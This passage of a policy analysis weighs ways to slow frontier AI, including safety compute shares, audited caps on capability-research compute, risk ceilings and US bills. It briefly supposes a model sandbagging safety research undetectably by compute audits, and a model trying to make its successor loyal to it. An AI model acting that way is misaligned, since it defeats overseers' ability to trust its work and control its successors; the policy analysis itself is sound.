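Raising safety research's share of spending from 5 to 10 per cent adds 0.21 to the speed of learning, while raising it from 20 to 25 per cent adds only 0.12. Even so, a fivefold increase in safety compute cuts risk by 29 percentage points, because the extra knowledge builds up over the months.

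Nobody has measured this rule. Gan assumed both the square root and the half that needs no compute, and the results depend heavily on these assumptions. If the other half grew with the fifth root, one of the alternatives he tests, a 25 per cent share would speed up learning by 19 per cent instead of 62.

The timing of the increase matters as much as its size. If companies raise the safety share to 25 per cent only three months before the end of the takeoff period, as they might under ptd's trigger, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to about 72 per cent, compared with 46 per cent if they raise it at the start. A late increase leaves little time for the extra knowledge to accumulate before the most dangerous models arrive.

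### How competitors would respond

The table assumes that nobody changes speed. When Gan holds all three companies in his race to a 25 per cent safety share, they raise capability research from 50 per cent of compute to the remaining 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 53.6 per cent, so the faster race cancels about 8 of the 29 percentage points by which the extra safety research would have cut the risk. With a 10 per cent safety share, the companies raise capability research to 59 per cent and the risk is 67.5 per cent.

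As with the audits in the White House accord, moving fast becomes less dangerous, but the reward for winning stays the same. The companies in Gan's model, however, earn nothing from customers during the takeoff period, so they lose no revenue by giving customers no compute. A real company needs revenue to pay for its chips, so it would probably speed up less, and 53.6 per cent may be too pessimistic.

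In this model, a common rule on speed lowers the risk much more than a higher safety share does. The rule lowers it to 6 per cent with the usual 5 per cent safety share, and to 4.1 per cent with a 25 per cent share. But the rule also extends the takeoff period to almost six years. If it may delay the end of that period by no more than a year, the risk is 47 per cent, about the same as with a 25 per cent safety share at an unchanged pace.

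The two measures work much better together because safety knowledge is the speed of learning multiplied by the time available. If companies accept both the year's delay and the 25 per cent share, the risk is about 16 per cent under the same equations. By the end of the takeoff period, safety knowledge reaches about 2.5 units with the larger share alone, 2.6 with the delay alone and 4.2 with both, and each additional 0.69 halves the remaining hazard. A larger safety budget is therefore a poor substitute for slowing down, but it increases the benefit of each month of delay.

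### Customers or capability research

The extra compute for safety research can come from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two options in a separate model of a single company whose regulator sets all three shares of compute. If the compute comes from customers, better models still arrive on time, but customers get less use out of them in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, safety researchers also gain time before each stronger model arrives, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips freed when capability research ends.

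The loss from this second wait depends on whether customers can use the freed chips. Gan considers two extremes. In one, customers' share of compute jumps to 95 per cent as soon as the takeoff period ends. In the other, the chips suit only training and customers' share stays at 45 per cent. The table shows what happens when a company that already devotes about 15 per cent of its compute to safety adds one percentage point. Services are an index of the compute customers get and the quality of the models.

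| Source of the extra point | Cumulative hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they cannot | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking the percentage point from capability research removes a quarter more hazard in either case than taking it from customers, because it also delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months. But where customers can use the freed chips, that delay sacrifices a lot, and taking the point from customers sacrifices less. The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5 per cent of compute after the takeoff period. The point should come from customers if their share is higher than that, and from capability research if it is lower.

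Gan then asks how far a modest loss of services to customers could reduce the risk. He lets them lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. A constant safety share of 14.8 per cent uses up this allowance and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 per cent. Changing the share over time lowers it to 51 per cent for the same loss of services. The company starts with more than a third of its compute in safety research, then cuts the share in steps, back to 5 per cent by the time capability is halfway to the end point. Safety knowledge gained early protects people for longer, and customers lose less early on because there are fewer chips and weaker models to give up. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to 14 per cent. Allowing cuts in capability research as well lowers the risk by less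 than one further percentage point.

ptd's proposal has the opposite order, with a share that rises as models become more capable. Gan's order would be wrong if safety research became much more productive when it had stronger models to study. In his model, its productivity would have to more than triple over the takeoff period before rising productivity could outweigh the reasons for starting early.

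The figure of 51 per cent also depends on a limit that companies have not agreed to, because Gan's regulator keeps capability research at 50 per cent of compute. If the regulator controlled only the safety share, racing companies could speed up, as they do in his other model. So even a plan in which customers pay for everything and no AI model is delayed needs a limit on capability research.

The case for taking the extra safety compute from customers is also weaker than it looks. If capability research starts with more than 64 per cent of compute, it becomes the better source even if customers can use every freed chip, because cutting a large research programme by one percentage point hardly delays it. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 per cent of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, although that includes free users and internal use. The company also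 says that customers have historically wanted more compute than it could supply. Gan concludes that, on those accounts, extra safety compute should come from capability research. He concludes the same if the value of extra AI services falls off quickly, or if customers must give up much more than 11.5 per cent. The compute should come from customers if safety research is much less productive than he assumes, since slowing down then gains little.

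The proposal to spend a third of research budgets on safety would take money from capability research if the total budget stayed the same. In Gan's starting scenario, safety and capability research together use 55 per cent of compute. Giving a third of that to safety would split it into 18 per cent of all compute for safety and 37 per cent for capability. By his equations, the takeoff period would last almost two months longer and the chance of catastrophe would be about 47 per cent if nobody sped up again. If the same 18 per cent came from customers instead, the chance would be 53 per cent. Most of the benefit comes from the extra safety research, and taking the compute from capability research lowers the chance by about six more percentage points.

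### Whether money becomes safety

A company can buy chips faster than it can find researchers who can use them well. If research depends equally on labour and compute, as in Cotra's simple model, quadrupling the compute for safety while keeping the same staff only doubles the rate of discovery. To quadruple the rate, the company also needs four times as many equally good researchers. If every company tries to hire them at once, the first effect is higher pay. A company can instead retrain its own capability researchers, as Anthropic did on a small scale when it postponed a training run and moved staff into security and monitoring. This adds people to safety work and also slows capability research.

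AI could relieve the shortage of safety researchers. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude had not reached full autonomy, the top of Anthropic's scale, in any of the work the company measured. If models can also do safety research, a company can in effect add researchers by giving that research more chips, without waiting for universities to train people.

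An AI that can do safety research can usually also do capability research, and safety methods have often made models more useful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI with human wishes. The method, which uses people's ratings to teach a model how to behave, then helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Fixing the share of spending that goes to safety would give companies a reason to choose safety projects that also make their models more useful, and to label capability work as safety research wherever an auditor couldn't tell the difference.

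Gan tests how much this matters for a regulator that must set the shares before it knows how safety research works. A wrong guess about productivity does almost no harm, because nearly the same shares are best either way. But misjudging whether safety work also raises capability can leave the chance of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. If it does raise capability, customers get better models sooner and lose less, so the regulator could have required more safety research for the same loss to customers.

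A model might also do safety research badly on purpose, for instance because it pursues aims its developers did not intend. In Gan's model, raising the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent makes learning 1.62 times as fast. If AI did all the research and held back 38 per cent of its ability, learning would be no faster than before the increase. People still do or direct much of this work, so a model would have to hold back more to cancel the gain. An audit of compute would not reveal that a model was holding back, because the chips would be just as busy.

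## Capping the computing power used for capability research

A cap on capability research limits the speed of development directly, whereas a company can meet a safety minimum by taking compute from its customers without reducing capability research. Larsen and Dean proposed such a cap in a plan published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026. Companies would first disclose how they use their compute and let an outside auditor check the figures, which Larsen and Dean call *verified compute allocation disclosure*. The companies would then move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they are not very confident in any single detail.

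### From computer logs to a public figure

Under Larsen and Dean's plan, a company logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company also records the code, the datasets and any AI agent that launched it. When someone uses a model, the log includes the amount of text the model processed and a transcript, unless the company has promised the customer not to keep one.

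New chips do more work per hour than old ones, so the company converts all its computing time into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle because chips were spare, broken or newly delivered.

Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the resulting split, along with its method, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 of the research projects it did not count as capability work, chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute used by these uncounted projects had really gone to capability research, there would be about a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 was mislabelled, though a reader would still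 have to recognise it as capability work.

Larsen and Dean want companies to publish these figures where misreporting carries a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that California law requires, and later move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect legal liability to make chief executives and boards check the figures carefully themselves.

The last step is an outside audit, which Lifland divides into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the company used its known compute as it reported, and that it has no hidden compute. He argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs both checks, including plans that don't mention compute. For example, an auditor can't confirm that a company is keeping a new model away from its researchers without knowing how it is using all its chips.

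Verified disclosures could be useful even before anyone agrees on a limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a joint slowdown depends on companies noticing quickly when a rival speeds up, and a fortnightly report would help them do that.

### Where the compute would go

Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with an invented company. The figures are not measurements of any real developer.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
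|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Monitors that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Initially, about 2 per cent of the company's compute serves customers in ways that also feed back into training. Larsen and Dean count this as capability work, so their capability totals are 66 per cent before the change and 20 per cent after.

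Suppose a regulator instead set no cap and told the company to put 11 per cent of its computing power into other research. The company could take the extra seven points from the share used to serve customers, cutting it from 19 to 12 per cent, and leave capability research at 64 per cent.

A cap has the opposite gap, because it doesn't require any safety research. In the example, only about a sixth of the compute taken from capability research goes to other research, and a company could use all of it to serve customers instead. In August, the AI Futures Project had proposed two minimums that would close both gaps, 70 per cent of compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for capability research.

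### Where the estimate of a year comes from

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an *intelligence explosion*, the runaway stage of recursive self-improvement, by about a year. This cap is slightly tighter than the one in their illustration.

A cap leaves less compute for experiments, for AI agents that work as researchers and for training runs. How much this slows the discovery of better methods depends on who does the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

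progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A cut from 64 to 15 per cent leaves a company with 23 per cent of its former research compute. If people do all the research and none leave, progress falls to 52 per cent of its earlier pace. If AI agents do all of it and their labour shrinks in proportion to the compute, progress falls to 23 per cent. Companies are between these two cases and moving towards the second, so a cap slows them more as they automate.

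A rough calculation shows how the cap could cause a delay of about a year. One forecast is that a company with a tenth of its usual research compute would have a takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8 times. Scaling that to the smaller cut from 64 to 15 per cent gives a slowdown of about three times. In one run of the AI Futures Project's model, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027, five and a half months after the cap would begin. At a third of the speed, the same progress would take about 17 months, a delay of just under a year.

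The delay therefore depends on how fast the explosion would have been. If it would have taken three months, the same threefold slowdown adds only six months. This is a weakness of the cap, because people would most want extra time in a very fast explosion. The waiting periods discussed earlier, by contrast, have a larger effect when development is faster.

Gan's equations give a smaller delay. If all three of his companies cut capability research from 50 to 15 per cent of their compute, the takeoff period grows from 18 months to about 25, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to a little under 60. The delay is smaller because his companies start with less compute in capability research, and because their pace depends only on the square root of that compute, so each cut slows them less.

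Tadepalli argues that recent history supports a limit on research compute. He thinks METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for their experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to below half. That would make research compute a better target than METR's figure suggests, but his argument relies on Anthropic's incentives, and outsiders can't see how much compute its researchers received.

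Larsen and Dean say a year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover or to deal with the other problems of self-improving AI. They want governments to use the year to set up a more durable limit, probably an international agreement. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that China would need only about a year to catch up if the United States halted, so an American cap couldn't run for much longer than that.

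### Why the cap wears off

A cap set as a percentage of a company's total compute rises as that total grows. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then after 12.6 months a 15 per cent cap allows as much compute for capability research as the company's 64 per cent share did before the cap. After that, it allows more. Compute for capability research stays about a year behind where it would have been without the cap, but it grows at the same rate as before.

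In some models, the growth rate of compute sets the growth rate of AI ability. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, and finds that if compute grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. A fixed percentage cap cuts compute once but leaves its growth rate unchanged. To halve the growth rate when compute doubles every six months, a regulator would have to halve the cap each year, from 15 to 7.5 per cent and then to 3.75. The paper's model assumes that software alone cannot drive an intelligence explosion, the case that most worries the AI Futures Project.

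Better methods also weaken the cap, because they get more out of each chip. As AI agents become better researchers, the same compute provides more research labour. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 pretraining improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett doubts that compute caps alone can do enough to hold back innovation. Among the improvements that took significant resources, the compute needed doubled every year. If a company's total compute quadruples in a year, its 15 per cent allowance can cover twice as many such projects. Still, a cap limits how many ideas a company can try at once, even if each successful one would have fitted under it.

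The AI Futures Project had already identified a related weakness in August. Limiting capability research to a constant share of computing power gains most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time late in the takeoff period, when going too fast is riskier and smarter models could help with alignment. It therefore suggested that a government measure capability regularly and adjust the shares.

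elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post under the forum names of Lifland and Dean, rates a cap as about as good as a waiting period or slightly better. The post favours combining them if politics allows, because a cap slows research at once while a waiting period helps more in the long run. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger would rather block companies from using their new models in-house.

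OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed limiting what models can do instead of what goes into them. Each company would commit not to cross a given level of pretraining loss or some other measure until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. More chips and better methods would bring a company to the limit sooner but would not loosen it. Kaplan sees three drawbacks to using loss, including that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lifland adds that if companies delay only their training runs while their methods keep improving, they build up a *software overhang*, a stock of unused advances that could cause a sudden jump later or that a rival could steal.

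### What counts as capability research

Capping capability research also requires defining it. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) sets three conditions for the definition. First, restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction should still do so when companies rename or rearrange their projects to escape the definition. Third, reasonable experts should usually agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how useful it is.

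The simplest definition that meets all three would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield reject it for two reasons. Companies should be able to use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and serving customers spreads both the power of AI and knowledge of what it can do beyond the companies themselves. So they exclude some kinds of work, and several of these are hard to separate from capability research:

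- **Safety research that makes models more useful.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback is an example from the past. Larsen and Dean count any work that increases capability, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield would exempt only narrow safety work.
- **Product development.** Fitting an existing model to an accountant's software hardly advances the frontier. A better coding tool might, if the company's own researchers use it too.
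- **Serving customers.** This normally falls outside the definition, but if a company trains on what its models produce for customers, it is also generating data.

Westover and Sheffield say that if the definition proves too hard to apply, a regulator could drop the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product work. They don't try to say exactly which projects improve AI because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy. They also ignore work that needs very little compute.

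In doubtful cases, proponents of the cap would rather count too much work as capability research than too little. Suppose a company may use 15 per cent of its compute for capability research. If reviewers wrongly count harmless work that uses 3 per cent, the company has 12 per cent left for real capability research, and progress is somewhat slower than the rule intended. If they wrongly exempt capability work that uses 3 per cent, the company can use 18 per cent in total. The second mistake is also likely to grow, because the company has a reason to put more work into whatever category the reviewers exempt.

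But counting too much research toward the cap can discourage the safety work a slowdown is supposed to make room for. If a project that might count as either safety or capability research has to compete with model training for the same 15 per cent, the company may cancel it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose principles for laws that apply only to models above a given cost or amount of compute. The principles are meant to prevent gaming without discouraging companies from reducing risk responsibly. These aims conflict whenever the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable.

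The AI Futures Project's August proposal tried to avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish the results of all work in their safety allocation and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. However, safety researchers might avoid using their company's best methods in experiments so as not to reveal them, and their results might then not apply to its best models. The group would start with a 5 per cent minimum, small enough to tolerate even if all of it went to capability research, and raise it towards 25 per cent once the rules worked.

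### How accurate an audit would have to be

Companies have a reason to game any such limit. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks limits on inputs have become popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but he calls them "fairly easy to game". Larsen and Dean acknowledge that their basic four steps are not robust enough to verify a real slowdown, because a binding cap would put companies under much more pressure to distort the figures than a voluntary report does. They warn that reports could mislead even without deliberate deception, and that a company's leaders might not know about cheating by their staff. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6 per cent even under strong pressure.

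If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15 per cent might really be using 21, or 40 per cent more than the cap allows. By Tadepalli's formula, the extra compute would speed up the discovery of better methods by about 16 per cent if research labour stayed the same. That would be a real breach, but most of the slowdown would remain. The same error would do far more damage to the August plan, which leaves only 5 per cent for capability research, because a company could be using more than twice what it reported. Regulators who want to tighten the cap as its effect fades would therefore need more accurate audits each time.

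### Cost, confidentiality and companies outside the scheme

In Larsen and Dean's example, the company has 2.7 times as much compute for customers after the change. If customers bought all of it, the company would earn as much as before even if the price of that compute fell by 63 per cent. That could make a cap cheap or even profitable at first. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move more of its compute from research to serving customers, though Leicht notes that a cynic would attribute this to Meta being better at selling products than at making breakthroughs. The later cost is less certain, because customers would wait longer for better models and a company might struggle to sell all its compute if a rival outside the scheme had a better product.

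Auditors would need roughly the access of a trusted employee, including to code and datasets that a company would never show a competitor. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies may want to keep this information private, and that monitoring traffic inside data centres could threaten customers' privacy unless auditors took technical precautions. Rivals might also infer from a sudden rise in the published capability share that a large training run had begun.

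The most serious objection is that developers not bound by the cap could catch up. An uncapped rival that puts 64 per cent of its compute into capability research needs only 23 per cent as much total compute as a capped company to match that company's capability research. A second-tier American developer could reach that level, so a cap on only the largest companies might give the lead to the next largest.

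Most Chinese companies are further behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. At that ratio, Anthropic would still have more than twice as much compute for capability research under the cap as the two companies together. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the United States' overall compute advantage over China at about nine to one and concludes that the United States can afford to slow down. Parrack expects this advantage to become more valuable as AI improves, because more compute will mean more AI researchers and more experiments.

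Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. With the nine-to-one ratio and three equal American companies, each company would have three times as much compute as all of China. If China's total is one unit, a 15 per cent cap would let each company use 0.45 units for capability research, while a single Chinese project that divided its compute as the companies do now would use 0.64. Each American company would then have less compute for capability research than the Chinese project, unless the companies pooled their research too.

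## Speed limits set by United States law

If Congress capped only the largest American companies, the next largest could take the lead. Congress could avoid this by limiting every developer in the country, so that no company would fall behind a domestic rival by complying. Competition law would not prevent this, because the companies would be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement among themselves.

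An American law can't bind Chinese developers, so unless China slows down too, the United States can slow down only until its lead runs out. In Gan's model, a common rule that can add at most a year to development still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published four ways for the US government to slow its own companies. The group had spent less than a week on them and called them tentative. It would start with the simplest and move on to limits that work better but need more preparation:

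1. **A temporary stop** to all improvement of frontier models, including those a company uses only in-house.
2. **Minimum shares of compute**, for example 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that the company publishes.
3. **A limit on the models that may do AI research**, for example only those that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group would choose either this or the minimum shares.
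4. **A ceiling on risk**, which each company would have to stay below.

A company could get around minimum shares by having an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buying the data back, or by training on records of what its customers do. The group would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. It thinks whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the shares if penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors inside the companies.

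The nine-month rule would have little effect if AI adds little to research, so people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast have less reason to oppose it. Under the rule, the public would probably use a new model before the company's own researchers could. A Chinese developer with access to a newly released American model could then use it for AI research months before the company that built it, so the rule would work much better if companies could deny such developers access.

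### How a ceiling on risk would work

The AI Futures Project thinks a risk ceiling would be the best of the four if a government could run it well. Several outside assessors would get employee-level access to every frontier company. Each would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would average the estimates, weighting them the same way for every company. Each company would have to make a safety case that its plans kept its risk under the ceiling.

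A company could comply by slowing down, by using safer methods that are ten times less efficient, or by paying for better monitoring. If it caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to it, the company would have a strong reason to withdraw that model, which would help more than building the successor slowly. The company could also speed up where its safety case was strong.

The group gives an example with three companies. Assessors expect the takeoff period to last 18 months at full speed, with a 75 per cent chance of takeover. They think a ceiling could lower this to about 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China, which would mean an average risk of roughly 1 per cent a month for each company. If each company's monthly risk is *m* and the takeoff period lasts *T* months, then

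total risk = 1 − (1 − *m*)^(3*T*)

A monthly risk of 1 per cent gives a total of 42 per cent over 18 months. The full-speed figure of 75 per cent corresponds to about 2.5 per cent a month.

The result depends on how long the takeoff period lasts and how many companies there are. If the ceiling stretches the period to 30 months, 1 per cent a month adds up to 60 per cent, and each company would have to stay below about 0.6 per cent a month to keep the total at 40 per cent. A fourth company would raise the 18-month total from 42 to 52 per cent. A regulator would therefore need to set a total for the country and divide it among the companies, instead of fixing one monthly figure for each.

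The 75 and the 40 per cent are the group's own illustrative judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about how fast takeoff will be and how hard alignment is.

Even the target, a risk of 1 per cent a month, is very high by the standards of other industries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The target is equivalent to about one in 73,000 per hour, and the failure would be humanity permanently losing control of its future. The group concedes this, but fears that companies would struggle to achieve even 1 per cent.

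Nobody knows how to measure such a risk accurately. METR's risk report on AI companies, which the group cites as a precedent, gives no numerical estimates. If assessors put the risk at 1 per cent a month when it is really 2, the 18-month total is 66 per cent. Companies would also press the assessors to find their models safe. The group worries that a badly run version of this limit could crowd out limits that are harder to game.

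### Amodei's five principles

Amodei moved towards speed limits during 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for an American regulator modelled on the FAA. Qualified outsiders would test each large model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed. He thought stronger measures might be needed if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but that it was too early to design them.

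By the end of November he was asking for them. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wants any law to include:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risk each time it starts to train a new frontier model or to use one in-house, and discloses serious incidents.
2. **Mandatory testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both their release and their training or use inside the company.
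3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** The law prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement, for instance by imposing a waiting period.
5. **Pacing across the industry.** The law moderates how fast the capabilities of the whole industry advance.

Only the last two would limit speed directly. But the power to block internal use is an important addition to the June plan, because a company can improve its models for months without releasing anything.

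Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he also opposes any weakening of liability, so a company that complied with the law could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

### The bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI and a fourth to ban its most advanced forms. None had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the first three, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

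| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main control | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July version in a House committee; one sponsor has since revised it | Outsiders check each company's safety framework | None |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | A model needs approval before release | None directly |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft, released on 2 December | Government evaluators test models inside companies | A regulator may require limits on capability growth or inputs |
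| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Outlaws superintelligence and its precursors | A pause in advanced development |

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists two more Republicans and another Democrat as sponsors. Under the bill, each company would write its own safety framework. A government-licensed private organisation would judge whether the framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the company followed it. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write the main rules, according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

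The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress’s best* praises the bill for keeping technical standards out of the statute, so that they can change as AI does. A critical post on LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, notes that the bill would let the government order a company to suspend a model, even one used only in-house. Such an order could stop a dangerous project, but otherwise a company with an approved framework could develop AI as fast as it liked. Trahan's revised version contains no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

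Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is stricter, because it would bar companies from selling any advanced model without approval. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had argued that Congress let social media companies regulate themselves and must not repeat the mistake. But requiring approval before release would do little to slow AI self-improvement, because a company could still use a model in-house while awaiting approval, unless the regulator blocked the model altogether.

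The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals with pace. The draft would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to set and keep limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources they put into development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on resources could be a compute cap like Larsen and Dean's. A limit on improvement could use an index such as Epoch AI's, where the best score rose by about 15 points in the year after November 2025. A limit of seven or eight points a year would roughly halve that pace. Companies can't predict exactly how capable a model will be, so a model that exceeded the limit might have to go unused until the limit rose enough to allow it.

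The draft sets no numerical bound, and its wording suggests that companies would specify the bounds themselves. Its effect would depend on how strict a bound CAISI insisted on.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, instead writes the prohibition into the law itself. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the act would also ban systems with any listed "precursor" trait and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects in its headline that the list is broad enough to cover existing systems. In November Casar named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement.

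### Whether a law could arrive in time

The present Congress ends at the start of January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses, but they will need two thirds of each to override a Trump veto. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto any AI regulation. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The administration's SI ("super intelligence") Force has meanwhile acted without Congress, giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

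Even a law that passed quickly might come too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months, so a bill signed in January 2027 would start to limit speed in July 2028. If the AI Futures Project's illustrative 18-month takeoff began on the day the bill was signed, it would end just as the limits took effect. In August the group's members gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the Automated Coder, the milestone that starts the takeoff period, and in November they moved their forecasts earlier. The Commerce Secretary would have emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, but these are for acute danger. The AI Futures Project's own plan puts the steps in a more practical order, with a crude stop first and better rules developed while it lasts.

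### Whether a domestic limit would hand the lead to China

The main objection to all of these plans is that American companies would obey while Chinese ones carried on. The AI Futures Project replies that a domestic limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and weaker methods to steal. In August, it put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

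Those two figures imply that the group attributes between a third and two thirds of China's progress to American work. If China would need 12 months without that work to make the progress it now makes in four to eight, it would be moving at between a third and two thirds of its present pace, and American work must supply the rest.

The share matters a great deal. Call it *d*, and suppose that any American slowdown reduces this part of China's progress immediately and in proportion. The total delay the United States can afford before China draws level is then

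delay = lead ÷ (1 − *d*)

If the United States has an eight-month lead, slowing down delays AI development by eight months when China depends on nobody, 12 when American work supplies a third of China's progress, and 24 when it supplies two thirds. The delay is the same whether the United States stops completely or goes at half speed, because at half speed the lead lasts twice as long but each month adds only half a month of delay.

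The AI Futures Project offers no evidence for its estimate. Anthropic's account of 16 million fraudulent exchanges is evidence that Chinese companies copy American outputs, and DeepSeek's quick reply to OpenAI's first reasoning model suggests that they also learn from what American companies release. Neither shows how much slower China would be without this help. But Kimi K3's strength at front-end coding suggests that a Chinese company can match the frontier in at least one area, though nobody knows how much of that strength came from copying.

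The acceleration of late 2025 offers a partial test. If the pace of American progress doubled in October 2025 and Chinese companies, then eight months behind, kept a steady pace, their lag would stay at eight months until June 2026, when they reached the American level of October 2025. It would then widen to 11 months by December. If the lag instead stays near eight months into 2027, then probably either American progress is speeding up Chinese progress or Chinese companies have sped up their own research by automating it.

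Amodei would combine domestic limits with measures that hold China back directly. He wants strong export controls on chips and the equipment to make them, a block on Chinese use of data centres abroad, better protection against theft and a crackdown on distillation. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills. Moonshot expects that its releases would slow down without overseas computing, which suggests that such controls can work, but enforcement is weak. In early December, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had been unaware of it.

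Racing also does little for the American lead if China can steal what American companies build. The AI Futures Project argues that companies that slowed down while quickly improving their security could end up further ahead at the stage that matters most. It adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close. To do that, officials would need to know how good China's unreleased models are and be able to lift the limit quickly. A limit set by a regulator, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be easier to lift than a ban written into law.

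The objection is therefore strong against a domestic limit meant to last many years, but much weaker against one of about a year, which is all the AI Futures Project expects the United States to gain by acting alone.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Regulatory capture* is when an industry, or its largest companies, bends regulation to its own advantage. A company with billions in revenue can afford auditors and lawyers that a start-up may not, so strict rules can protect the leading companies from competition. Amodei acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his support for regulation attracts this accusation.

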